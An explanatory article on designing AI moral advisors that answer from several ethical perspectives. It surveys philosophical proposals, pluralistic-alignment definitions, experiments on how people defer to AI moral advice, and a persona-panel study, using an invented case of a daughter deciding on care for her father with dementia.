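# AI moral advisors that answer from several ethical perspectives

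## What a multi-perspective moral advisor is

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that helps a person decide what is right to do but leaves the decision to them. Early proposals described a system with a single voice, which either recommended an action or questioned the user about one. A multi-perspective advisor answers from several standpoints. A standpoint may be an ethical theory such as utilitarianism, a religious or cultural tradition such as Catholic or Confucian ethics, or the position of someone affected by the decision. Anyone can now make a crude version in minutes by telling a chatbot to answer as a Kantian, but it is much harder to make one whose answers are faithful to each standpoint and useful to the person asking.

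Take an invented case. A woman promised her father, who has early dementia, that he would never enter a care home. He has now fallen twice, and she is exhausted. She has three options:

- (A) to go on caring for him herself;
- (B) a care home;
- (C) a live-in carer, whom the family would pay by selling his house.

Much of what she wants to know is factual, including how likely another fall is, how long the money from the house would last, and what her father now wants. An advisor could help with all of that and still leave her stuck, because these facts don't determine how much a promise should matter compared with a broken hip.

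### Advice from the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) named the idea and first stated it in full in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the philosopher Roderick Firth's 1952 proposal that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with approval. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, holds all of them in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion about it, judges consistently and is otherwise an ordinary human being. Critics objected that no such person exists. Giubilini and Savulescu argued that software could bring people closer to that ideal.

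Their advisor keeps the observer's detachment and consistency but not its omniscience, because working software needs some criterion for picking out the relevant facts. The user's own values supply that criterion, so the advice is conditional on them, unlike the judgments of Firth's observer. If the system tells the daughter that she ought to hire a live-in carer, the advice means "if these are your principles, you ought to hire a live-in carer".

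The system would learn a user's principles by asking what she thinks is right in various situations and working out rules from her answers. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but does not always know what Catholic teaching requires could choose a version programmed by Catholic experts, and a utilitarian could choose a utilitarian version. A panel of moral experts would set filters in every version so that none recommended killing or stealing. The advisor might also rank options, but only by how closely each fits one set of standards, the user's.

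This suits a person who knows what she values but lacks the time or the facts to act on it. The daughter, however, values both keeping her word and her father's safety, and a system that first requires her to rank the two is requiring her to answer the very question she needs help with.

Giubilini and Savulescu expected their advisor to sometimes unsettle people's values. A utilitarian whose advisor tells her to give most of her income to charity might decide to give more, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. They describe this as a move towards reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the state in which a person's principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together. She can reach it by adjusting both within one moral outlook (narrow reflective equilibrium) or by also weighing that outlook against its rivals (wide reflective equilibrium).

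Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, doubted that surprising advice would give many users second thoughts about their values. They argued that once a user has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the advice, and she need not understand how it follows from them. If the machine broke down, she would decide little better than before. The design also doesn't prompt her to question those values, and people who seldom revise their values will have even less reason to do so once a machine that seems reliable has based its advice on them. Neither paper tested an advisor on actual users, so both positions on how often surprising advice leads to second thoughts are guesses.

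### Questions instead of advice

Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant instead. The user offers a solution first, the assistant questions it, and the user makes the final decision. Suppose the daughter says that she must keep her father at home because she promised. The assistant might ask what evidence she has that he is safe there, and what she and her father meant by "care home" when she made the promise. It would look for gaps in her argument, tell her what the main ethical theories and ordinary opinion hold, and warn her if she had slept too little to think well. After she decided, it would help her carry out the decision.

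*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara 2021) developed the design under the name SocrAI. The system would apply standards of good reasoning (consistency, precise concepts and factual support) but hold no moral principles of its own about what to do. Lara also added an exercise in imagining how other people think and feel, aided by virtual reality. Soon after ChatGPT became famous, one researcher told Nautilus that nobody had developed SocrAI commercially, though some companies had approached Lara.

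One worry is that a machine with no values of its own would only train people to argue cleverly. Lara replies that many moral positions would fail the tests of consistency and fact. This reply has some force, but the tests are less neutral than they look. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to press users for one ultimate criterion that makes all their judgments cohere, and some philosophers think no such criterion exists. Lara also holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives everyone's beliefs and interests equal consideration. Someone who thinks a daughter owes her father far more than she owes a stranger may doubt that this is the right starting point.

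Lara accepts that several irreconcilable moral positions can each be acceptable, and concludes that the assistant should offer the user the widest range of valid options. A single neutral questioner then has to summarise views it does not hold, from Kant's to the Vatican's. One way to avoid this is to present each view through a separate advisor. *AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) proposes AI mentors that each draw on a different wisdom tradition.

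### What different perspectives bring to the case

Consequentialist ethics judges an act by its results. Its best-known form, the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, adds up the well-being of everyone affected and counts each person equally. A consequentialist advisor would consider the risk of a third fall under A, B and C, how content the father would be in each place, how long the daughter can go on before her own health fails, and how many years of care the house would buy. The promise matters only for its effects, such as the father's distress if she breaks it.

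Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some acts are right or wrong in themselves, whatever their overall results. Immanuel Kant grounded duties in respect for persons. In the twentieth century, W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, and held that any of them can yield to a weightier one. For a duty-based advisor, the promise is a reason against B even if the father has forgotten it. A and C both keep the promise. The advisor would also ask whether the father's dementia leaves him able to release her from it, and whether he agrees to the sale, since the house is his.

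In virtue ethics, which in the West goes back to Aristotle, the central question is what a person of good character would do, someone honest and kind who can judge what a situation requires. Care ethics grew out of the work of Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings in the 1980s. It starts from relationships in which one person depends on another, and centres on attending to the needs of that particular dependent person. Many of its defenders insist that the carer's needs count too, so in their view the daughter's exhaustion matters morally as well as practically.

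Confucian ethics grounds morality in roles, above all those of parent and child. A child owes a parent *xiao*, usually translated as "filial piety", which requires reverence as well as material support. In the *Analects*, Confucius remarks that people feed their dogs and horses too, and asks what the difference is without reverence. A Confucian advisor would start with the daughter's role rather than her promise, because she would owe her father care even if she had promised nothing. It would ask who would wash and feed him, whether paid staff could do so with the respect he is due, how present she would remain, and whether a daughter this tired can still care for him with reverence. The last question counts against A, even though an oversimplified view of filial duty would clearly favor it.

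The duty-based and Confucian advisors might both favour C, but for reasons that depend on different facts. If the father, while lucid, released his daughter from her promise, the main duty-based objection to B would no longer apply, but the Confucian concern about handing him over to strangers would remain.

### Why offer more than one

People disagree about moral questions. Lara and Deckers cite MIT's Moral Machine project, which asked over two million people how a driverless car should choose between victims and found that the answers varied with cultural tradition. But disagreement alone does not show that a user should hear several views, because one of them might be right. Three positions in moral philosophy offer reasons to present more than one, and each has different consequences for an advisor's design.

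Moral pluralism here means the view that there are several genuine values and no single one underlies the rest. If it is true, the promise and the father's safety both have a real claim on the daughter, and an advisor that leaves out a perspective may miss part of what matters. Further thought may help her choose, but she may be unable to meet both claims.

Relativism makes the truth of a moral judgment depend on a culture or group. Giubilini and Savulescu think relativism is indefensible as a theory, but they still regard a relativistic advisor as a sensible first step. They also point out that relativism does not imply that all moralities are equally good. For a relativist, the advisor needs many perspectives because its users belong to different groups, and each user needs only her own group's perspective. A daughter who grew up between two cultures would then need to know which one is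 hers, and relativism gives her little help in working that out.

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which ethical theory is correct, rather than about the facts. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) distinguishes it from failing to do what one knows one ought to do, and from being sure of one's values but unsure what they require in a particular situation. In the paper's example, a diner named Flora hears her friends argue about meat and begins to wonder whether she has always given human welfare too much weight against that of animals. Consulting several perspectives reduces her risk of relying on the wrong theory, and it makes sense for her to give more weight to the theories she finds more probable. A pluralist has no use for such probabilities, since she holds that values such as promise-keeping and safety can both be valid.

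### Three kinds of pluralism in AI

AI researchers use "pluralism" in a different sense, to describe how a model's outputs relate to a range of human views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three versions, and the daughter would get a different kind of answer under each.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model meets the standard if its response contains the whole set. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model that meets this standard might tell the daughter: "You could go on as you are, which keeps your promise but may harm your health. A care home would have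 staff near him day and night, but moving him there would break your promise. With a live-in carer, you would keep the promise, but he would lose his house. Thoughtful people choose each of these options, for the following reasons."

One weakness of the definition is that a view can pass the test of evidence but fail the test of popularity, or the reverse. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn that a badly chosen window of views produces false balance, where positions are presented as equally supported when they are not.

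Steerable pluralism requires a model to answer questions faithfully from a specified perspective. If the daughter asks for a Confucian view, she might get: "You owe him care given with reverence. Ask first whether you can still give it, and how you would stay part of his days if others did the heavy work." *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts fitting a model to one user's values as steerable pluralism, a category that includes Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor. The builder has to decide which perspectives to allow, and defining one too broadly (as "Asian values", for example) invites stereotypes.

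Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x for a reference group g, and the right side is the share of people in that group who give it. Imagine a survey in which 45% of adults favour the care home, 35% the live-in carer and 20% care by the daughter. Over many runs, the model would answer "Choose the care home" 45% of the time. The daughter, who asks once, gets a draw from a lottery. Distributional pluralism is therefore a poor way to advise one person, though it has real uses in simulating a population or piloting a survey.

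Wu and Bodhwani add that any claim to pluralism must state whose judgments define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. For example, the answers that British adults in general find reasonable may differ from those that British adults who look after a parent find reasonable. In the literature they reviewed, 29 papers pursued one of the three aims and named such a group, which gave 38 pairings of aim and group. Only four pairings concerned Overton pluralism, the kind closest to an answer that lays out all the options.

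### The order of the decisions

Someone who sets out to build a multi-perspective advisor meets the design decisions in roughly this order.

1. What the user receives: a verdict, a map of options, or separate voices. This comes first because a map can do without weights, whereas a verdict needs some rule for combining the perspectives.
2. Which perspectives to include. A set drawn only from modern Western theory could miss filial duty altogether, and a set of twenty would bury a tired reader.
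3. How to build each one, so that the Confucian voice is more than a utilitarian with quotations.
4. Whether to weight the perspectives. The usual numbers are credence, the probability someone assigns to a theory being correct, and choiceworthiness, how good an option is according to that theory.
5. Whether to combine them by arithmetic or by negotiation, as in a moral parliament, where delegates for each theory bargain and vote.
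6. How to show the disagreement that remains without false balance.
7. How users choose among the perspectives, and what keeps them from picking whichever one excuses what they already wanted to do.
8. How to test the result, both against the opinions of real people and for reasoning that holds steady when the daughter words her question differently.

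## Choosing between a verdict, a map of options and separate voices

The daughter describes her situation and asks what she should do about her father. The answer could take one of three forms.

The advisor could give a verdict with reasons: "You should hire a live-in carer. That keeps your promise, means someone is with him at night, and lets you sleep. Losing the house would be hard, but another fall or your own collapse would be worse." Several perspectives may have contributed to this answer, but the user can't tell which ones, or whether one of them favoured something else.

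The answer could be a map of options. Like the earlier example of Overton pluralism, it would list what each option protects and what it gives up, without recommending one. It might then add: "The choice between the home and the carer depends mostly on whether he can still release you from the promise, and whether he would mind the sale more than the move."

With separate voices, she could instead choose a Confucian mentor from a short list and ask whether hiring a stranger amounts to handing her father over. The reply might read: "That depends on what you still do yourself. If the carer lifts and washes him so that you are rested when you sit with him, you may serve him better than you do now." She could then put the same question to a Kantian mentor and get an answer mostly about whether her father has agreed to the sale. She could take that answer back to the Confucian mentor and continue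 for as long as she wants.

### The argument for many mentors

Volkman and Gabriels arrive at their modular design after rejecting an AI oracle that supplies the right answers. Nobody could check such an oracle without already knowing the right answers, and people who obeyed it would lose the practice they need to notice its mistakes. They also cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose subjects condemned a case of consensual, one-off incest and often could not say why. They take this as evidence that people understand their own moral outlook poorly, and therefore argue that learning to articulate and defend a view is an improvement even when no one knows which view is correct.

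An advisor that leaves the decision to the user does little to improve her if it works from her existing values, much as Lara and Deckers had objected. If it steers her towards an ethical view she doesn't share, she can only obey or carry on as before, as she would with an oracle. To avoid both problems, Volkman and Gabriels propose building many advisors, each openly partisan. They complain that the Socratic assistant of Lara and Deckers is too bland to be Socratic, since the real Socrates was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". Their system might contain a virtual Socrates, a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, along with modern thinkers and even rival modules from one tradition. The modules would argue with the user and perhaps with each other, much as scientists who favour different hypotheses expose one another's biases. Developers could add them one at a time. As a sign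 that this is feasible, they cite a version of GPT-3 trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose output Dennett experts often mistook for his own writing.

They expect critics to complain that a bewildering array of perspectives makes moral improvement harder. They agree, and think that making things harder is a philosopher's job. The conversation may end in *aporia*, the Greek term for an impasse.

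This is persuasive as an account of moral education but less convincing as a way of answering the daughter. Volkman and Gabriels measure success by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity of a person's contributions, as a teacher would with a philosophy student. The daughter could do well on all four and still not know what to do on Monday.

The comparison with books also obscures a risk. She won't find advice about her own father in the *Analects*, but a virtual Confucius can tell her to keep him at home. She then has a verdict under a respected name, possibly from a mentor she picked because it was likely to agree with her. Volkman and Gabriels claim that their approach minimises the risk of moral disengagement, but nothing in the modular structure stops a user from choosing one module and doing as it recommends. They acknowledge that whether such conversations improve anyone's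 moral thinking is an empirical question, which they did not test.

### Authority machines and inspiration machines

How the user treats the advice may matter more than the number of voices giving it. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish two ways of learning from someone, deference and inspiration. Sonja defers to Rahij when he tells her it is raining and she believes it because she trusts him. He inspires her when he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself. What she learns by deference is only as good as Rahij's reliability, whereas inspiration relies on her own judgment, so even a joke or a bluff can prompt it. Inspiration is therefore better suited to learning from language models, whose sincerity and expertise are both in doubt.

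Critics of moral deference give three reasons for avoiding it. A person who knows that an act is wrong but doesn't understand why can't apply the lesson to a new case. People also owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, because if everyone deferred, no one would catch an authority's errors. And virtue needs practice, which people miss when they take moral advice on trust.

The deskilling argument, which draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, holds that moral judgment is a skill that fades without exercise. An advisor that gives its users conclusions leaves them fewer occasions to practice, so they may become worse at moral judgment than they were before they had it. On this view, gaining other skills can't make up for the loss, as it might for losing the ability to read a map, because moral skill is valuable in itself and part of being human.

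Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give GPS navigation as their example of actual skill loss, and extend it to morality by analogy. The risk must also depend heavily on how often people ask for advice. The daughter will face a decision like this perhaps twice in her life, and one verdict is unlikely to weaken the moral judgment she uses every day. The risk is greater for someone who consults a chatbot before each awkward text message.

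Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish authority machines, which issue directives for users to follow to the letter, from inspiration machines, which help users make up their own minds. Either kind can use questions or statements. The question "Are you sure you want to put your father in a home?" works as a directive, while the statement "you are treating the promise as if only its wording counted" can prompt a user to think, provided they take it as something to argue with. The designer therefore has to get users to take the output seriously without treating it as settled. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai think the Socratic assistant has the best chance of doing this. A verdict could in principle do it too, if people weighed the reasons that came with it.

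### What a single recommendation does to people

Two teams have tested whether people do weigh them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used the bridge version of the trolley problem. They asked American participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge if his body will stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read one piece of advice. It recommended either pushing or not pushing, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor", which made eight groups. The team preregistered the study and analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who could afterwards correctly identify both the advisor and the advice.

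| Source and type of advice | Judged pushing right when advised to push | Judged pushing right when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Whether the advice included an argument made no significant difference, and neither did its source. Yet participants did notice the arguments, rating ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with one (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without (3.29). Krügel and colleagues infer that people find dilemmas distressing, take any advice as a way out, and find their justification afterwards. In support, they note that participants who followed the advice rated identical text as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT, as if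 to make up for the chatbot's lack of moral authority. Another possible explanation for the higher rating is that people expect less of a chatbot and are more easily impressed by it.

The dilemma is far-fetched, and the ChatGPT answers date from December 2022. Because every group received advice, the study also cannot show how much each recommendation changed people's judgments. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used ordinary dilemmas instead. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. UK participants answered on a 100-point slider from the self-interested option to the altruistic one.

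In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Answers were about 13 points more self-interested after self-interested advice than after altruistic advice (p = .001). The supposed author had no significant effect on answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

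In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to be useless. When asked about teammates who don't do their share, this version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated it far lower than the good version. All of them then received sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma. Among people who had used the good version, self-interested and altruistic advice moved answers about 24 points apart, and the effect was not significantly weaker among people who had received absurd advice.

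The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave. It always recommended the self-interested option, with good reasons, no reasons (it restated the dilemma at similar length) or ridiculous ones, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. The type of reasons affected how far people moved (partial η² = .10, a medium-sized effect), but only because of the ridiculous ones. Recommendations without reasons shifted answers about 7 points towards the advice, and good reasons did not shift them significantly further. Ridiculous reasons shifted answers about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted. They conclude that people defer to each piece of advice so long as it "seems good enough".

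A weakness of the good-reasons condition is that it reused the self-interested passages from the first study, where participants rated such advice 39 out of 100 for quality on average, against 79 for the altruistic passages. Reasons that people find weak may be a poor test of whether reasons matter. Still, two teams with very different dilemmas got the same result, which gives some reason to doubt that explaining a verdict will keep the user from simply accepting it.

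The endorsement of one option seems to have influenced people, and a map leaves it out. But neither team showed participants a map or a set of disagreeing mentors. A reader might still take the option given the most space as the recommended one, or follow whichever mentor she consulted last.

### Identifying, presenting and settling a dilemma

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Tassella, Chaput and Guillermin, 2023) distinguishes the skills of identifying a dilemma, presenting it and settling it. An advisor can have any of these skills without the others, so a designer can treat them as separate tasks.

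They also sort dilemmas by cause. In a symmetrical dilemma, the same reason supports both options, as when a guard in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* forces a mother to pick which of her two children will die. An ethical dilemma comes from conflicting values. An epistemic dilemma comes from the limits of human attention and foresight. The daughter's dilemma is partly ethical and partly epistemic.

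To identify a dilemma, their system scores how well each action serves each of the user's values. Let Q(s, a, m) be the score of action a in situation s for moral value m, and let Q_th(s, a, m) be the highest score that action could have reached. The user sets a threshold ζ_m between 0 and 1 for each value. An action is acceptable if

Q(s, a, m) / Q_th(s, a, m) ≥ ζ_m for every m,

and the situation is a dilemma if no action is acceptable. With invented ratios for the running case:

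| Option | Promise | His safety | Her health | His house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: care by the daughter | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| B: care home | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C: live-in carer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the daughter enters only the promise, his safety and her health, each with a threshold of 0.6, C passes on all three and the system reports no dilemma. If she adds the house with a threshold of 0.5, C fails. A and B already fail on other values, so the system now reports a dilemma. The method is therefore good at catching a conflict the user has overlooked, but it can only check the values that someone has entered. It also misses a familiar kind of dilemma, in which two options are both good enough and she still can't choose.

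Tassella and colleagues illustrate the idea with household electricity use, where a system can learn its scores from repeated feedback. The daughter's decision provides no such feedback, so the useful skill for her is presenting. Tassella and colleagues would have the advisor gather what the user has in mind, what she knows but isn't thinking of, and what she doesn't know, including options she has missed. This is close to a map of options, and for the daughter it could include a temporary night carer, which is not among the three options she listed.

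They are more cautious about having the advisor settle the question. Either the advisor relies on a ranking of values that people can dispute, or it has to admit that no ethical choice exists.

### Whether a machine could settle it for her

In 2025, philosophers debated whether such limits are permanent. The debate began when Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, contrasted beliefs about geography with decisions about how to act. Truths about geography form a consistent system. If Paris is west of Prague, anyone should believe it, so I should too. Queloz argues that moral truths are less systematic, and that the less systematic they are, the more of the deliberation must be left to the person who will act.

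Leuenberger (2025) argued in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* that the personal nature of such deliberation counts against advisors tailored to the individual and in favour of generalist ones. Queloz (2025) took up her argument in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* and added that the same lack of system limits generalist advisors too.

The daughter's case gives some support to both of them. She is partly working out how much this promise should count in her life from now on. Her past choices do not settle this, and a confident prediction based on them might pre-empt her decision. A generalist advisor can set out what anyone in her position would have to consider, but has no basis for telling her which consideration should outweigh the others.

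In a separate commentary, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz worries about the power a personalised advisor would have over its user. If they disagree about what she really values, the advisor can cite 132 earlier occasions on which she felt differently. She may find that record hard to resist, even though it doesn't prove the advisor right. Separate mentors that share one memory of the user would have the same advantage over her.

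The case against an AI advisor giving verdicts depends on morality being as unsystematic as Queloz thinks. A convinced utilitarian would deny that it is, since she believes a single principle determines every moral answer and the remaining difficulty is calculation. She has no objection in principle to a machine that delivers verdicts, provided it calculates well.

### The case for a verdict

People who are not utilitarians may also want a verdict, most obviously when a decision is urgent. If the hospital calls at four to say that it will discharge her father in the morning, a long discussion with an advisor speaking as Epictetus won't help her. Volkman and Gabriels concede that urgency can justify sacrificing other values, even accuracy, though they insist that the quality of the answer still matters. But usually only the next step is urgent, so an advisor can recommend a night carer for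 two weeks and leave the decisions about the house and the promise for later.

Some questions also have an answer that every credible perspective accepts. Suppose the daughter asks whether she may sell the house without telling her father, while he can still understand what a sale means. A duty-based advisor objects to the deception, a Confucian one to the disrespect, and a consequentialist one to the distress and the family quarrel when he finds out. Presenting these answers as a range of options would suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. The advisor should give a verdict of no and include the reasons from each perspective. The designer has to check that the perspectives really agree, because several personas running on one model may agree only because they share its tendencies.

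Michał Klincewicz, whom Volkman and Gabriels discuss, raised the related objection that an advisor with no moral commitments could make users who start with bad values more consistently wrong. A map of options that excludes nothing has the same fault. The designer can avoid it by leaving out options that no credible perspective supports, but must then judge which perspectives are credible.

A company can also use maps to avoid defending a recommendation, which leaves a tired user to make the decision alone. Krügel and colleagues similarly argue that moral dilemmas are so common in everyday decisions that a chatbot which always declined to advise on them would be fairly useless. One way to spot an evasive map is to ask whether the advisor could send it unchanged to another family. If so, it contains nothing specific to this father, this promise or this house. In a good map, the advisor takes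 a clear position on the facts, on where the perspectives agree, and on what would favor one option over another.

Finally, language models may now give good verdicts. Landes, Francis and Everett cite work from 2025 in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. But highly rated advice can still be wrong, and training a model to be more decisive would not make its advice more likely to be right. Volkman and Gabriels add that people are tempted to rely more on a more competent machine. Landes, Francis and Everett hold that morality "requires tough calls and lost sleep". This is a better argument against relying on verdicts habitually than against giving one tonight to a woman who has already lost a lot of sleep.

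### Which form a given question calls for

None of the experiments compared the three forms directly, so the order of steps below rests more on argument than on data.

1. Answer the factual questions first. If her father, in a clear hour, would gladly release her from the promise, much of the conflict disappears and she may need nothing more.
2. Check for danger and deadlines. If she must act before she can think, give a verdict on the next step only, choose a step she can undo, and tell her that it is provisional.
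3. Put each option to every perspective separately. Where all of them reject an option or all favour one, tell her so directly and give their different reasons.
4. Where they disagree, give a map without a recommendation. For each option, name the fact or value that would decide for or against it, and add any option she has missed.
5. Offer a mentor when she wants to understand one consideration better, or when the decision is months away. A reader this tired should not have to start from a list of six.
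6. If she has read the map and still asks for a verdict, ask which way she is leaning and why. Then give a conditional one, such as "if keeping your word matters more to you than keeping the house, hire the carer", together with the strongest objection to it.

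## Choosing which traditions and standpoints to include

An advisor can tell a user when all its perspectives reject an option, but its designer may have created that agreement by accident, by leaving out perspectives that would have disagreed. For example, a daughter may ask whether a stranger should wash her father. If the advisor includes only utilitarian, Kantian and Aristotelian perspectives, it may not mention that having a stranger wash him could matter in itself, however well the stranger does it.

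### Four ways to draw up the list

The easiest method is to copy the contents page of an ethics textbook, which gives consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and probably care ethics. Philosophers have argued over these theories for so long that the best objections to each are in print, and a designer can check a persona against them. For the daughter, the list covers the promise, the risk of another fall and her exhaustion. It is weaker on what she owes her father simply as his child. Ross counted gratitude among the basic duties, but a debt of gratitude depends on what the father did for her. Confucian duty goes further. Mencius praised the legendary king Shun for his devotion to a father who had tried to kill him. The textbook list also leaves out religion, which is a serious gap if she and her father pray together.

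A list of cultural and religious traditions fills both gaps. Traditions also include practices, so a persona can advise her on how to visit and what to do at the bedside, as well as on where he should live. The list is less useful to a user who belongs to no tradition. Its personas may also overlook people outside the family. Under option C, the live-in carer may have left her own parents in another country to look after somebody else's. Catholic social teaching covers the treatment of workers at length, but a Catholic persona asked about a father will probably discuss him rather than the carer.

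A designer who lists the people affected by the decision will immediately include the carer and a brother who expected half the house. The father needs someone to speak for him, arguably two people: one for the man who asked for the promise and one for the man he is now, who may want something else. But the list provides no standard for comparing claims. It can also omit the promise entirely, because once the father has forgotten it, nobody has an interest in pressing it.

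Surveys show which positions people hold, but a persona also needs the reasons for them, which a count of choices doesn't supply. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports the views of adults in 25 countries on nine behaviours, including abortion, gambling and divorce. None concerns the care of a parent, so a list drawn from this survey wouldn't cover the daughter's case. A survey written for her case could count how many people would choose A, B or C. But one person may choose the care home because safety comes first, and another because he thinks nobody owes a parent this much.

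A designer can combine these methods by taking claims from the people affected and using the theories and traditions to work out how much each claim should count. A survey can then show whether the list has missed a view that many likely users hold.

### Two panels on one shortage of ventilators

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, put theories, a religious tradition and stakeholders on one panel, then replaced two of the members. His system, ADEPT (the AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit), has AI personas debate a dilemma and vote on a fixed set of options. In the test case, an invented health authority in England expects 58 patients who could need a ventilator within 72 hours, and has 32 machines. The panel had to recommend one of four rules:

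- Option 1: give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive in the short term, reassess every 48 hours, and move a machine to someone else if its user gets worse.
- Option 2: rank patients by the same score, and settle any tie for the last machine by a lottery with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas or front-line health staff.
- Option 3: allocate once by the score, and never take a machine from one patient to give it to another.
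- Option 4: follow option 1, but add a point for essential workers.

A written file gave each persona a basic principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding, a style of argument and some "forbidden moves". The deontologist, for example, could not treat consequences as decisive, and the consequentialist could not appeal to rights unless the consequences of those rights justified them. One model, OpenAI's o3, played every persona. Each persona made an opening statement, replied to the others and cast a secret ballot with a written justification. Zohny then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, do a first analysis of the transcripts, and checked that analysis against the originals.

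| Persona | Vote in debate 1 | Vote in debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Consequentialist | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Option 2 | Option 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Option 2 | not on panel |
| Care ethicist | Option 2 | not on panel |
| Deontologist | not on panel | Option 3 |
| Legal arbiter | not on panel | Option 2 |

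Option 2 won 4 to 2 in both debates, with a different group of supporters each time. Zohny writes in the abstract that four of the continuing personas changed position, but the votes show three. The disability-rights advocate chose option 2 both times as the rule least damaging to disabled patients, whose existing conditions can worsen their scores.

The nurse first wanted the flexibility to move machines to patients who could still benefit, but in the second debate objected to removing a ventilator purely for another patient's advantage. The virtue ethicist moved from the lottery, which combined science with "neighbourly concern", to a covenant of care that staff must not break. The consequentialist had claimed that option 1 would save six to nine more people than a static rule. With a lawyer and a Kantian taking part, it put the loss at under 2% of survivors and held that public trust,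 fewer lawsuits and lower staff turnover outweighed it. It never explained where these figures came from, and Zohny himself calls the new reasoning "adaptively convenient".

Zohny ran each debate only once. He set o3 to a temperature of 0.7, at which the same prompt can produce different text each time, so chance may explain some or all of the three changes. He accepts that two debates are too few to judge consistency. Twenty runs of each panel would have shown whether the nurse usually favours option 1 on the first panel and option 2 on the second. He also replaced two members at once, so we can't separate the effect of adding the lawyer from that of removing the care ethicist.

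The paper claims that the choice of perspectives can "materially change the outcome", but the same option won by the same margin in both debates. The panels did differ on taking a machine from one patient to give it to another, which got two votes in the first debate and none in the second. The stable result is hard to interpret because, as Zohny suggests, o3 may lean towards options that look fair or uncontroversial, whatever persona it is playing.

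The consequentialist's change of mind is the most instructive of the three. Lawsuits and lost trust are consequences, so a competent consequentialist would have counted them without prompting from the legal arbiter. The arbiter therefore seems to have contributed missing considerations more than a rival set of values. In the daughter's case, every perspective needs to know whether she has the legal authority to sell the house. A designer should give that information to all of them rather than add a lawyer persona with its own vote.

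ADEPT still gives some reason to choose panel members carefully for an advisor that produces a map of options. The second panel's transcript had more about duty and legal risk and less about faith and relationships than the first's. Users who read different transcripts would have come away with different ideas of what was at stake.

### Grounds for leaving a view out

No advisor can include every view, so its designer needs a criterion for leaving some out. If the criterion is the number of adherents, the result depends on whom the designer counts. According to Pew Research Center, 5% of adults in Germany, 39% in the United States and 96% in Nigeria call homosexuality morally wrong. If an advisor included any view held by at least a tenth of the public, it would exclude this one in Germany and include it in the United States. In Nigeria it would exclude the opposing view, and a gay Nigerian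 who asked for advice would get no perspective on which he had done nothing wrong. Kantian ethics would probably be excluded everywhere, since few people outside philosophy departments would call themselves Kantians. The number of users who hold a view can justify adding it, but a low number is a poor reason to drop it.

Internal coherence is a better test if the designer requires only that a perspective not give opposite answers to the same question, since contradictory answers can't guide anyone. A stricter version favours theories with a single principle over views such as Ross's, which list several duties and leave their ranking to judgment. Testing for coherence also doesn't exclude absurd perspectives. The rule "Always do what the oldest person in the room wants" is coherent, but it would leave the daughter's decision to a man with dementia.

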